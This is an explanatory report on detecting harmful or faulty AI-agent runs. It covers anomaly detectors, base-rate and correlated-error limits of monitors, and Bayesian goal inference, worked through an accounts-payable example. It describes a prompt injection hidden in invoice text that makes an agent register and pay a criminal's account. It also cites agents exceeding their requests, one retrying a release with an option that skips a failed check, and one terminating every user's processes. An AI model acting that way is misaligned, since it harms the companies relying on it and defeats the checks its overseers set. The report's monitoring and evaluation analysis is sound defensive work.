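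Finding the faulty step was harder. TrajAD gave the right step and a roughly matching description of the fault in 53.8% of cases, while none of the other models reached 10%. Requiring the description matters because models could score about 71.5% on position alone, often by guessing. The researchers conclude that general-purpose models cannot locate such faults regardless of size, but they compared TrajAD only with models of up to eight billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about much larger models.

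The main test used the same 13 tasks as the training data, which is the situation in which Zavrak found inflated scores. In a more informative second test, the researchers left the simulated physical environments out of the training data and tested TrajAD on them. Its F1 score was 83.1%, compared with 83.8% after full training, but its success at finding and describing the faulty step fell from 52.5% to 38.3%. The training data still included all three kinds of fault, so the test does not show how TrajAD would handle a new kind.

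TrajAD is meant to let an agent return to the state before a fault and try again, instead of starting over. In accounts payable, it would have to catch the fault before the agent pays, because resetting the agent does not bring the money back. TrajAD's definition of inefficiency is also risky for this kind of work, because it counts a run as inefficient if a shorter one would achieve the same outcome. By that standard, the purchase-order match is an unnecessary step, since R-L-P leads to the same payment.

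### Google's Agent Anomaly Detection

Reading every trace with a language model is expensive, so the product described in Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* first uses cheaper statistical and small machine-learning models to scan all sessions for outliers. A language model then reads the outliers and decides whether they are threats. If necessary, a third layer examines individual tool calls and their parameters.

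Google announced the product in April 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform* reports that it works alongside an existing service that looks for known signs of attack, such as connections to malicious addresses. In September, the product was available only to customers Google had admitted to a private preview. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) list no wider release between 9 September and 21 October.

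Help Net Security's *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* describes an example in which a user asks an inventory agent for 100 items at a time. The agent keeps calling the same tool from a different starting point each time until it has copied the whole catalogue. No call fails or breaks an explicit policy. The first layer flags the number of calls and the repetition, and the second classifies the activity as systematic scraping by the user. The alert has a severity of "critical" and a probability of 95%, and includes recommended measures such as limiting how often the user can call the tool.

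Google publishes the types of threat the product covers, its technical requirements and its alert format. Google Cloud defines the confidence score as the likelihood that a session contains a true anomaly. But neither its overview nor the article gives a recall, a false-positive rate, a description of any test data or the share of sessions that the first layer passes on. Without such figures, customers cannot know whether alerts with a 95% probability are correct 95% of the time. They may later be able to measure some of this themselves, because Google is working on custom detectors that users can check against past traffic.

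The system can catch only the harmful sessions that its first layer passes on to the language model. If the first layer passes on 80% of harmful sessions and the model recognises 90% of those, the overall recall is 72%. The suspicious payment would be hard to detect with a filter that looks at volume and repetition, because it consists of four different calls. It is not public whether the first layer also considers the order of calls.

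Another limitation is that the results can arrive too late to stop a harmful action. The analysis runs separately from the agent, so it does not slow the agent down, and a customer can use the results to block later tool calls. But in the recorded run, the payment came three seconds after the edit. An alert that arrived a minute after the edit could prevent the next payment to the new account but not the first.

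### Requirements and weak points

The methods suit different companies because they need different things.

| Method | Clean history | Labelled faults | Capable language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markov model | Yes | No | No |
| TraceAegis | Yes | No | Yes, to write and check the rules |
| TrajAD | Correct traces as a starting point | Yes, but they can be synthetic | Yes, to create the faults; a small one does the checking |
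| Google's product | Not stated | Not stated | Yes, as part of the service |

A company with a thousand clean invoice runs can build a Markov model from them in an afternoon, but one whose agent has just started work might prefer a detector like TrajAD, which was trained on other agents' traces.

Every method that depends on history has trouble with valid new solutions. Suppose the company gives the invoice agent a new tool that checks suppliers against a sanctions list, and the agent uses it before each payment. A Markov model and TraceAegis would flag these runs until someone updated the baseline. TrajAD has no record of the company's usual procedure, but it might still flag the extra check as unnecessary. A system that blocks unfamiliar calls, such as Agent-Sentry, could stop the agent from working altogether if the system's language model also misjudged the check.

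Long tasks make this problem worse. If each step has a 1% chance of being valid but new to the baseline, a run of four steps has a 4% chance of containing at least one such step. The chance rises to 33% for 40 steps and 87% for 200. The normal traces in the TraceAegis tests averaged fewer than five calls for the clinic and nine for procurement, so the results don't show how well the method works on an agent that runs for hours.

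Faults absent from the training data are mainly a problem for detectors that learn from examples. Liu, Zhang and colleagues could test for this weakness by leaving one of their three kinds of fault out of the training data, as they did with one of the five domains. A detector trained on synthetic examples may also learn the quirks of the program that generated them. Zavrak cites an earlier detector, trained on about 35,000 synthetic traces, that flagged 66.7% of harmless runs. A company that wants to use such a detector can check for this problem by running it on a few hundred of its own harmless traces and counting the alerts.

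## Unusual actions and harmful actions

An alert based on a deviation score does not show whether anything went wrong, because the cause may be a rare but proper action, a mistake, a breach of a rule or deliberate harm. The table gives an example of each from accounts payable, plus one of harm that looks entirely normal. The surprise scores come from the Markov model of invoice runs. As before, E is an edit of bank details and M is a purchase-order match.

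| Case | What happened | Run | Surprise in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare but proper | A supplier changed banks, a clerk confirmed it by phone, and the agent registered the new account | R-L-E-M-P | 6.2 |
| Mistake | Two suppliers have almost the same name, and the agent registered the new account under the wrong one | R-L-E-M-P | 6.2 |
| Breach | The change of bank was genuine, but the purchase-order system was down and the agent paid without the match that company rules require | R-L-E-P | 9.0 |
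| Deliberate harm | Hidden text in an invoice made the agent register a criminal's account and pay into it | R-L-E-P | 9.0 |
| Harm that looks normal | An employee ordered goods that never arrived, and an accomplice sent the invoice | R-L-M-P | 0.27 |

No threshold on this score separates the harmful runs from the harmless ones. The legitimate change of bank scores the same as the mistake, the breach scores the same as the fraud, and the invoice for goods that never arrived has the lowest possible score. A monitor that checks arguments might detect the mismatched supplier names. It would find nothing wrong with the invoice for the missing goods, because the agent did its job correctly and the only evidence that they never arrived is in the warehouse.

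Each case calls for a different response. After a proper change, the company should release the payment and perhaps add the run to the baseline. After a mistake, it should correct the record and check whether the agent has confused other suppliers. The breach in the table cost nobody any money, but someone has to decide what the agent should do in the next outage. After a fraud, the company should call the bank immediately and search for other invoices with the same hidden text. The categories can overlap, since most frauds also break a rule.

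An agent can cause harm that someone else intended. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that blocks dangerous actions by the company's coding agent. The article gives four reasons for such actions: the agent is overeager, it makes an honest mistake, a prompt injection redirects it, or the model pursues a goal of its own. In one blocked example, a software release failed a preliminary check, and the agent tried again with an option that skips the check. The second attempt was a breach, but nobody involved meant any harm.

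### The base-rate calculation

Suppose a company's agents complete 10,000 runs, of which 10 are harmful. A monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate flags 9 of the harmful runs and about 100 of the 9,990 harmless ones. Only 9 of its 109 alerts are true, so its precision is about 8%. In general:

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

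Better recall hardly helps, because even a monitor that caught all 10 harmful runs would have a precision of only 9%. For half its alerts to be true, a monitor that caught 9 of the runs could raise only 9 false alerts, a false-positive rate of 9/9,990, or about 0.09%.

The base-rate fallacy is judging a test by its accuracy while ignoring how rare the condition is. Axelsson applied it to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He imagined a small network that each day produces a million audit records and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records, for a base rate of 20 in a million. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, precision is 66% even with perfect recall, and 58% with 70% recall. In the published tests he examined, anomaly detectors had false-alarm rates at least ten times too high by this standard, though some detectors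 that looked for known attacks came close to meeting it. He acknowledged that his intrusion figures were assumptions, and he found only one suitable study of anomaly detectors.

Axelsson's false-positive rate is per event, and for agents too it matters whether the rate is per action or per run. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of actions, and its errors are independent, it will flag about 4% of harmless four-step runs. In the example above, that would mean nearly 400 false alerts and a precision of about 2%.

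Low precision may be tolerable if there are few alerts. At 60 invoices a day, 10,000 runs take about eight months, so 109 alerts come to roughly two every three working days. Axelsson, however, expected a security officer who kept finding nothing to start ignoring alarms, even with time to investigate them all. He relied on studies of operators in power stations, factories and ships, because nobody had run such experiments in intrusion detection.

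Published precision figures for agent monitors depend just as heavily on the base rate. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports a precision of 0.97 to 0.99, but 144 of its 165 test runs were failures. The paper states that most flags would be false alarms at realistic failure rates. For example, if 5% of runs failed, a detector with a 10% false-positive rate would have a precision of at most 34%.

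*StepShield* (2026) calculates precision for a test set in which 8.1% of runs were rogue. A language model acting as judge had a recall of 95.4% and a false-positive rate of 5.6%, so its precision was 60%. Fixed pattern rules had a recall of 86% but flagged 78% of harmless runs, so their precision was 9%. The paper calls 8.1% a realistic base rate, but a company would probably switch off an agent if one in twelve of its invoice runs were harmful. If one run in a thousand were rogue, the same judge would have a precision of 1.7%.

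Mistakes are more common than fraud, so they are easier to detect with reasonable precision. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) describes a detector for runs in which an agent claims success but has failed. When the detector flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, it found 72% of the false successes, and half of its flags were correct. These figures imply that about 7% of all runs were false successes. Even so, the paper recommends the detector only for choosing which runs a person should review.

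### Sommer and Paxson's argument

Sommer and Paxson (2010), in *Outside the Closed World*, asked why so few organisations used machine learning to detect anomalies in their networks, despite the large amount of published research on it. The same techniques worked well in spam filters and product recommendations, but they argued that intrusion detection is a different kind of problem.

Machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its examples than at finding things unlike any of them. A spam filter learns from both spam and ordinary mail, but an anomaly detector usually learns only from normal activity and has to treat everything else as suspect. This assumes that the examples cover all normal activity, which they rarely do, because network traffic varies so much. Errors also do more harm in intrusion detection than in product recommendation. A shopper can ignore a bad book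 recommendation, but a false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed intrusion can do serious damage.

Sommer and Paxson also described a "semantic gap", in which a detector flags unusual activity but the operator has to find out what it means. They considered sound evaluation very hard because realistic data is scarce and attackers adapt. They advised researchers to look for a narrow, well-defined kind of attack and to examine why a detector succeeds or fails, instead of reporting only its scores.

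The complaint about evaluation still applies to agents. Liu and colleagues made the faulty traces for TrajAD by altering correct ones, and faulty traces made up half of the dataset. Such data can show whether a detector recognises the faults the researchers introduced, but is little help in estimating how many false alarms it would raise in ordinary office work.

The argument about examples is weaker than it was in 2010. A language model's training data includes descriptions of invoice fraud, so the model doesn't have to detect fraud only as a departure from normal behaviour. It can also generate an explanation for flagging a run, which narrows the semantic gap if the explanation is correct. But it may not have information about whether the company authorised the action.

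### Snowflake's 610 flagged sessions

In October 2026, the data company Snowflake published a review of 610 sessions that its detector had flagged in internal use. The detector analyses the sequence of actions in a session, mainly to detect people using agents for cyberattacks or other unauthorised access. Reviewers examined the original requests, what the agents did, whether anyone had authorised those actions, and the outcome.

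| Verdict | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 21 | 3.4% |
| Candidate | 2 | 0.3% |
| More context needed | 26 | 4.3% |
| Authorised engineering or security work | 561 | 92.0% |

Even if all 28 unresolved cases were real, only 8% of the flags would be correct. Most of the flagged work was security reviews, troubleshooting, permission checks, analysis of monitoring data and code optimisation. Much of this involves the same steps as an attack. For instance, an engineer who checks which databases an account can open does what an intruder with a stolen password might do first. Snowflake concluded that neither the technique nor the model's confidence was a good substitute for context.

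The confirmed cases included misuse by people, as well as actions by agents that went beyond what the request seemed to allow. Some were attempts that other controls had blocked, so a confirmed case did not necessarily cause damage.

Snowflake warns that the figures do not measure accuracy in production, because the detector selected the sessions and the reviewers applied a conservative standard. Recall is also unknown. The 21 confirmed harmful sessions would represent a recall of 70% if there were 30 in all, but only 10% if there were 210, and precision would be the same in both cases. The false-positive rate is unknown too, because Snowflake does not say how many sessions the 610 were drawn from.

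To estimate recall, someone would have to review a large random sample of unflagged sessions. If one in 1,000 of these sessions is harmful, a reviewer has to read about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

A second account by Snowflake describes further trials. In about 12,000 runs by engineering staff, the detector flagged three people. One was a real case, in which an agent had terminated a process for every user of a cloud workspace. The other two people were doing development work that resembled mapping a network. Three language models also reviewed every trace, flagged or not, and people examined the cases where the models disagreed. Snowflake publishes no recall from this exercise. The company plans to offer the detector in its Cortex AI Gateway, so it has a commercial interest in the results, although the 561 authorised sessions count against the detector.

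Conventional security monitoring has a similar problem. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (2024), studied network alerts at an American supercomputing centre. They distinguish false positives, where the system mistakes harmless activity for an attack, from benign triggers, where it correctly detects what it was looking for but the activity has a legitimate explanation. Of 14.4 million alerts between December 2020 and July 2022, at least 49% were benign triggers, 27% came from failed attacks and 0.01% came from successful ones. The researchers could not explain the rest. Most of Snowflake's authorised sessions seem to be benign triggers.

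Yang and colleagues also had incident reports on successful attacks, so they could check what the alerts missed. The network alerts could not detect 4 of the 11 successful attacks from 2018 to 2022. The centre's network is unusually open and the study covered only one of its sources of alerts, but the comparison shows how a company can learn about a detector's recall from records that do not depend on it.

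### A second stage of review

One reply to the base-rate objection is that a more thorough second stage, like the language model in Google's product, can dismiss most of the false alerts from a monitor that uses little compute.

Anthropic tested such an arrangement on its coding agent. The first stage makes a quick yes-or-no decision, and the second reasons about the actions the first one flags. On 10,000 real tool calls by employees, the false-positive rate was 8.5% after the first stage and 0.4% after both. On 52 real cases of dangerous actions, the share that got through rose from 6.6% after the first stage to 17% after both. The second stage therefore removed about 95% of the false alerts and 11% of the true ones.

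If a second stage did equally well on the 109 alerts in the example, it would leave 8 true alerts and about 5 false ones. Precision would rise from 8% to about 63%, and recall would fall from 90% to 80%. This is a large improvement, but Anthropic's figures are for single actions by a coding agent. They also include only 52 dangerous cases, so the true miss rate could be from about 8% to 30%.

People can also provide the second stage. In a field study with 12 analysts at a security operations centre, *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* found that 83% of their decisions about real alarms were correct, though they rarely gave a correct justification. If the same accuracy applied to true and false alerts, analysts would keep 7 or 8 of the 9 true alerts and 17 of the 100 false ones, for a precision of about 31%. People may also pay less attention over time. According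 to Anthropic, users of its coding agent approve 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests may well deserve approval, but the company says people stop looking closely.

### Independent and correlated signals

Another reply is to require two signals. Suppose a second monitor also has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, and its errors are independent of the first monitor's. Requiring both monitors to flag a run catches 8.1 of the 10 harmful runs on average, but only one harmless run, so precision rises to 89%.

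Before any alert, the odds that a run is harmful are 10 to 9,990, or 1 to 999. An alert fires on 90% of harmful runs and 1% of harmless ones, so it multiplies the odds by 90. After one alert, the odds are 90 to 999, or about 1 to 11. After two independent alerts, they are 8,100 to 999, or about 8 to 1.

The second multiplication is valid only if the monitors err independently. When one supplier takes over another and dozens of bank accounts legitimately change, two monitors that read the same traces will probably flag the same harmless runs. The second alert then adds little evidence of harm, because the takeover explains both alerts.

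Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how far language models share errors when they judge which of two replies is better. Ten judges, made from five small open models with two kinds of prompt each, had an average error correlation of 0.21, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means they always err together. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at 91 to 93%, but their errors correlated at 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The error correlation between the large commercial models and the small open ones was only 0.07.

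The table applies these correlations to the two monitors in the example, keeping each monitor's recall and false-positive rate the same. For a false-positive rate *p* and a correlation *ρ*, the chance that both monitors flag a harmless run is *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

| Error correlation | True alerts from both | False alerts from both | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.1 | 1.0 | 89% |
| 0.07 | 8.2 | 7.9 | 51% |
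| 0.21 | 8.3 | 22 | 28% |
| 0.56 | 8.6 | 56 | 13% |

Even a correlation of 0.07 between two monitors produces eight times as many joint false alarms as there would be if they were independent. At a correlation of 0.56, adding the second monitor raises precision only from 8% to 13%. Monitors that read traces may be more or less correlated than judges that compare replies, so a company should measure how often its monitors' false alarms overlap on its own harmless runs.

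Adding more monitors brings diminishing returns. Hossain and colleagues estimate the effective number of independent judges as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* their average correlation. Their ten judges, with a correlation of 0.21, were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges, and the three commercial models, with a correlation of 0.56, to about 1.4. Adding more judges with the same average correlation cannot raise the effective number above 1/*ρ*, which is about 4.8 for the first group and 1.8 for the second. The formula describes how much the judges' average error rate varies, and they caution that it does not predict the accuracy of a majority vote.

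Buying the second monitor from another vendor may not be enough. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more shared errors among models from the same developer and among more accurate models. Hossain and colleagues confirmed that accurate models share more errors, but found about as much correlation between providers as within one. Shared errors also weaken Snowflake's check with three models, because people looked only at cases where the models disagreed and would not have reviewed a harmful session that all three missed.

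A signal from another source is more likely to be independent. Calling the supplier on a number already on file can expose a false bank account that every monitor accepted, and a warehouse record can show that the goods never arrived.

### Context and possible damage

Information about the task can remove many false alerts. In a three-week trial with security testers, Snowflake's detector initially found risky activity by every participant, but issued no alerts once it accounted for the authorised scope of their tests. If a list of confirmed bank changes explained 80 of the 100 false alerts in the invoice example, 9 true and 20 false alerts would remain, and precision would be 31%.

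The list can also hide fraud. If a criminal persuades a clerk to confirm two of the nine fraudulent changes, seven true alerts remain, and precision falls to 26% and recall to 70%. Anthropic found a related weakness in its classifier, which in most of the misses examined had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user's request to "clean up" a proposed code change did not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

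A company can also restrict monitoring to riskier runs, where the base rate is higher. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 runs contain a bank edit, and these include 9 of the 10 harmful ones. If the monitor keeps its 90% recall and 1% false-positive rate on these runs, it raises about 8 true and 2 false alerts, for a precision of 81%. But bank edits tend to trigger false alerts. If all 100 false alerts raised when monitoring every run came from these 200, the restriction would remove none of them.

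Weighting alerts by possible damage leaves precision unchanged but can make low precision acceptable. At 8% precision, an alert about a €12,400 payment represents an expected loss of about €1,000, so a €200 investigation is worthwhile. For a €40 payment, the expected loss is only about €3. The investigation breaks even for a payment of €2,500, which is €200 divided by the precision. This assumes that alerts about large and small payments are equally likely to be true and that investigating would prevent the loss.

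The amount of one payment can be a poor measure of damage. A €40 payment after a fraudulent change to a supplier's bank details may be a criminal's test, and every later payment to that supplier will go to the same account. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a broader scale, which Anthropic used to study flagged sessions. It runs from 0, for a fully reversible action confined to the user's own workspace, to 10, for irreversible harm to the whole company. On such a scale, the change to the bank details should score higher than the €40 payment because it puts all later payments at risk.

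## Inferring an agent's goal from its actions

After an alert, an investigator wants to know what the agent was trying to achieve. Its intent, as defined earlier, is the goal that best explains its actions, meaning the goal that is most probable given those actions. That probability depends on how well the goal predicts the actions and how common the goal is.

An agent works for other people and reads what strangers write, so the goal behind a run may not be the agent's own. The table lists four possible sources of the goal behind the suspicious run, R-L-E-P. The operator is the organisation that deploys and configures the agent.

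| Whose goal | Goal that would explain R-L-E-P | Where to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| The user's | Register a change of bank that the clerk has confirmed, then pay | The clerk's request |
| The operator's | Keep supplier records in line with the latest invoice | The standing instructions in the harness |
| The agent's own | Finish each invoice in as few steps as possible | Other runs in which nobody asked for shortcuts |
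| That of someone who planted an instruction | Get €12,400 into the account ending in 8843 | The invoice text |

An agent's "own" goal means a tendency that the model brings to the run without anyone in the run having asked for it.

Even without an attacker, an agent can use its tools correctly to reach a goal that the user did not intend, which *GIST-CMTF* (2026) calls "wrong-goal execution". For example, a clerk might write "update supplier 212", meaning the postal address, and the agent might replace the bank account. An investigator who saw only the tool calls could wrongly conclude that the clerk wanted to change the bank account. *IntentMiner* (2025) could make the same mistake because it prompts a language model to infer the user's intent from the tools called, their parameters and their results. If a planted instruction had caused the calls, the model could attribute the attacker's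 goal to the user.

### Bayes' rule and the changed bank account

For a goal *G* and observed actions *O*, Bayes' rule is:

P(*G* | *O*) = P(*O* | *G*) × P(*G*) / P(*O*)

P(*G*) is the prior, the probability of the goal before anyone looks at the actions. P(*O* | *G*) is the likelihood, the probability of these actions if the agent has that goal. P(*O*) is the sum of prior times likelihood over all the goals considered. The result, P(*G* | *O*), is the posterior, the probability of the goal given the actions.

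Suppose the company considers only two explanations for R-L-E-P, ordinary work and a planted instruction, and one run in 1,000 contains a planted instruction. Suppose also that the agent follows this sequence in 80% of runs with a planted instruction and does something else in the rest, such as handing the invoice to a person. The Markov model of invoice runs gives the sequence a probability of 0.00194 under ordinary work.

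| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted instruction | 0.001 | 0.8 | 0.00080 | 29% |
| Ordinary work | 0.999 | 0.00194 | 0.00194 | 71% |

The sequence of actions is 412 times as likely when an agent is following a planted instruction as when it is doing ordinary work, but ordinary work is 999 times as common, so it is still the more likely explanation.

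The investigator then finds that the new account number appears only in the invoice text, not in the clerk's request or on the list of confirmed bank changes. Suppose this finding is twenty times as likely if an instruction was planted. The odds of a planted instruction then rise from 0.41 to 8.3, and the posterior probability rises to 89%.

The factor of twenty has to hold among runs that followed R-L-E-P, because the calculation has already counted the actions as evidence. The factor will be lower if staff often let the agent register new accounts straight from invoices, since the account number will then appear only in the invoice in many honest runs. With a factor of two, the posterior would be 45%.

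Changing the prior changes the answer a great deal:

| Prior for a planted instruction | Posterior from the actions alone | Posterior with the account number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4% | 8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4% | 45% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 29% | 89% |
| 1 in 100 | 81% | 99% |

A company that has never found a planted instruction cannot easily choose between these rows without checking thousands of runs. It may be easier to judge whether planted instructions are common enough to be the more likely explanation. The threshold is about one run in 413 based on the actions alone, and about one in 8,250 when the account number is also considered. If the company thinks planted instructions are more common than the threshold for the evidence it has, it should treat the payment as probable fraud.

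The prior must refer to all runs, not to flagged ones. In the base-rate example, 8% of alerts were true. If an investigator used 8% as the prior and multiplied by the likelihood of the odd sequence, the posterior would be 97%. This would count the sequence twice, once for triggering the alert and once in the calculation.

The likelihoods are also uncertain. The history contains so few bank edits that the chance of paying straight after one could be anywhere from about 1% to 32%. These values give posteriors of 77% and 12% respectively, before the account number is considered.

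### Inverse planning

The likelihood of 0.8 was an assumption. A company has seen few runs, if any, with a planted instruction, so it cannot count how often such runs follow each sequence of actions. It needs a way to predict what an agent with a given goal would do.

A planner starts from a goal and works out which actions to take. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed that people understand each other by reversing this process. An observer assumes that others plan more or less rationally, predicts what someone with each possible goal would do, and uses Bayes' rule to find the goals that fit the observed actions.

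In their model, "more or less" means that the probability of an action is proportional to e^(−β × cost), where the cost is the expected cost of reaching the goal by way of that action and β measures how consistently the agent picks the lowest-cost option. Suppose one action leads to the goal in three steps and another in four, and each step has a cost of 1. The agent takes the shorter route 88% of the time with β = 2, but only 62% of the time with β = 0.5. The higher β is, the more strongly a detour counts as evidence against a goal. When β is low, almost any goal can explain almost any behaviour.

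In the first of three experiments, 16 people watched animations of a dot moving through a simple maze with three marked objects. The animation stopped before the dot arrived, and the participants rated how likely it was to be heading for each object. Baker and colleagues compared these ratings with several versions of the model. The dot had a single fixed goal in one version, could change goals along the way in another, and could visit an intermediate point first in a third. They also compared the ratings with a simpler rule based only on the dot's latest move. The version with changeable goals matched the ratings best.

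The participants also took into account what the dot could have done instead. When the dot moved around a solid wall, they initially thought objects A and B were about equally likely to be its goal. When the wall had a gap that offered a shortcut to B, the same path made them doubt that B was the goal.

The purchase-order match (M) has the same role in the invoice run. If the purchase-order system is working, an agent doing ordinary work has little reason to skip the match. If the system is down, skipping it is much weaker evidence of a planted instruction. Suppose that during an outage an agent doing ordinary work pays straight after 90% of its edits instead of 10%. The likelihood of R-L-E-P under ordinary work rises to 0.0175, and the posterior for a planted instruction falls from 29% to 4%, even though the actions are the same.

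A model for inferring an agent's goal needs to allow that goal to change because a prompt injection takes effect in the middle of a run. Suppose an agent handles 30 invoices correctly and the 31st contains a planted instruction. Under a model with one fixed goal, the first 30 payments would count as evidence against fraud, although the agent made them before reading the instruction. If the model instead assumed a new goal after every action, the inference would rest on the last step, an ordinary payment, and leave out the edit.

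### Plan recognition with an ordinary planner

Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, calculate the likelihoods with existing planning software, which searches for a cheap sequence of actions that reaches a goal. For every candidate goal *G*, they run the planner twice. One search finds the cost of reaching *G* by a plan that includes the observed actions in order, and the other finds the cost of reaching it by a plan that does not. If Δ is the first cost minus the second, the likelihood is:

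P(*O* | *G*) = 1 / (1 + e^(βΔ))

If the observed actions are a long detour on the way to *G*, Δ is large and the likelihood is close to zero. If the agent cannot reach *G* without them, Δ is minus infinity and the likelihood is 1.

Their 2009 method kept only the goals for which the observed actions fitted a lowest-cost plan, so a single detour could rule out every goal. The newer method ranks the goals. In the paper's example, an agent crosses a grid towards one of six points, but its route is not the shortest to any of them. After six moves, the cost of reaching point A is 11.2 with the observed moves and 8.1 otherwise, so Δ is 3.2. For point C, Δ is only 0.8. With β = 1, the likelihoods are 0.04 for A and 0.30 for C, which makes C over seven times as probable as A if both were equally probable at the start.

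To apply the method to the bank edit, we give each action a cost of 1 and assume that the agent can pay only into the registered account. Paying the old account normally takes four actions, R-L-M-P. If the agent edits the bank details first, it has to change them back, which makes six actions. Δ is therefore 2, and with β = 1 the likelihood of the edit is 0.12. Paying the account ending in 8843 requires the edit, so the likelihood is 1. But a genuine change of bank also requires the edit, so its likelihood is 1 in that case too. The edit therefore distinguishes a change of account from a routine payment, but it doesn't show whether the change is honest.

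The method would also fail to detect the missing match. Ramírez and Geffner assume that the observer may have missed some actions, so a plan fits the observations if it contains them in the right order, even with other actions in between. The proper sequence R-L-E-M-P contains R, L, E and P in order and therefore fits the suspicious run. This assumption is sensible when an observer sees a person only now and then, but a harness that records every call would have recorded a match if one had taken place. Baker and colleagues' formulation of inverse planning suits such records better because it uses the complete sequence up to the present.

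In one test, a simulated hacker tried to break into, vandalise or steal from several servers, and the program had to identify which of about 15 combinations of attacks was the hacker's goal. With 10% of the hacker's actions visible, the true goal was always ranked most likely, though an average of 1.8 goals tied for first place. With half of the actions visible, the true goal always ranked first alone. There were only 15 problems at each level of visibility, and the simulated hackers followed the most efficient plan, so the test does not show how the method would cope with an attacker who deliberately takes detours.

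### Language models as goal recognisers

A planner needs a formal description of every action and its effects, which few companies have for office work. A language model can roughly predict what someone with a given goal would do without that description. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a person and a robot build something together, but the robot is not told how the finished construction should look from the person's viewpoint. A language model lists plausible actions for each candidate target, then compares them with what the person has done. A monitor could compare an agent's actions in the same way with those expected under "genuine change of bank" and "planted instruction".

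Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, tested how well models infer goals when they receive no examples and no extra training. In the paper, published in May, they used four standard planning problems:

- Blocks World, in which the agent stacks lettered blocks, with about 20 candidate goals
- Campus, in which a student's movements reveal one of two activities
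- Driverlog, a delivery problem with drivers, trucks and packages, and about seven candidate goals
- Dock-Worker Robots, also with about seven candidate goals, but with plans that average 52 actions

The models received a formal description of the problem, the candidate goals and between 10% and 100% of the agent's actions. They had to give each goal a probability, name the most likely goal or goals, and then explain their reasoning. An answer counted as correct if the true goal was among those named.

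The comparison method came from planning research. It works out each goal's landmarks, the actions that any agent with that goal must take, and picks the goal with the largest share of its landmarks already observed. It was the only comparison method, so the results do not show how the models compare with Ramírez and Geffner's approach.

| Share of actions seen | Landmarks | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o | Qwen 3.5-9B |
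|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 67% | 47% | 44% | 3% |
| 30% | 59% | 69% | 37% | 32% | 7% |
| 50% | 69% | 77% | 45% | 36% | 7% |
| 70% | 87% | 86% | 55% | 38% | 21% |
| 100% | 99% | 97% | 79% | 45% | 25% |

These are averages over all problems, more than half of which were from Blocks World. GPT-OSS-20B, a small model that anyone can download, did much better than GPT-5.4, OpenAI's most advanced model at the time of the tests. GPT-OSS-20B's lead over the landmark method at 10% is partly due to the scoring, because it named 4.9 goals per problem on average and the landmark method named 1.3. GPT-5.4's score fell between 10% and 30%, probably because it named fewer goals, 2.0 instead of 4.6. On Dock-Worker Robots, GPT-4o was right only a quarter of the time even when it saw every action.

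Gusmão and colleagues also read a selection of the models' explanations from Blocks World. GPT-4o often contradicted itself, for instance stating that no candidate goal mentioned a certain block when several did. GPT-5.4 tended to commit to a goal too early. In one case it narrowed the list to four goals, including the right one, and then chose a wrong one. GPT-OSS sometimes mistook an intermediate arrangement of blocks for the final one. Qwen often gave no answer, and in one case it found a gap in the actions, declared the sequence impossible and stopped. All four models paid less attention to goals in the middle of the list, and GPT-4o favoured the first. A company that uses a model to infer goals should therefore shuffle the candidates and query the model several times.

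The test may have understated the models' ability, because they had to give their probabilities before their reasoning and the prompt did not mention that some actions might be missing. In other respects the test was easier than monitoring an agent. The true goal was always on the list, every reported action was accurate, and nobody was trying to disguise a goal. Speed is also a problem, since GPT-5.4 took between 7 and 18 seconds per problem on average and the payment in the recorded run came three seconds after the edit.

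### Why actions underdetermine goals

Different goals can lead to exactly the same actions, so better models and longer traces would not remove every doubt. Researchers have studied this problem mostly in inverse reinforcement learning, where the aim is to work out an agent's reward function from its behaviour. A reward function scores how desirable each action is in each situation, and can describe one goal or a mixture of many.

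Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, showed that even when an agent always acts optimally, its behaviour is consistent with a large set of reward functions. One of these gives every action a reward of zero, which makes all behaviour equally good. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function that makes the observed behaviour outperform the alternatives by the widest margin, but this rule of thumb can pick the wrong one.

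Observing an agent in more varied environments can help reveal its goal. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved that if an agent's choices contain a particular kind of randomness, an observer can recover its reward function by watching it pursue the same reward function in sufficiently different environments. The proof assumes that the observer knows how the agent turns rewards into actions.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped that requirement. They wrote about inferring what humans want, but the argument applies to any agent that may plan badly:

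1. At best, an observer knows what the agent would do in every situation.
2. This behaviour depends on two things the observer cannot see: the reward function and the planner, which is whatever turns the reward function into actions.
3. For any reward function at all, some planner produces exactly the observed behaviour. The simplest example is a planner that ignores the reward and always does the same things.
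4. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function.
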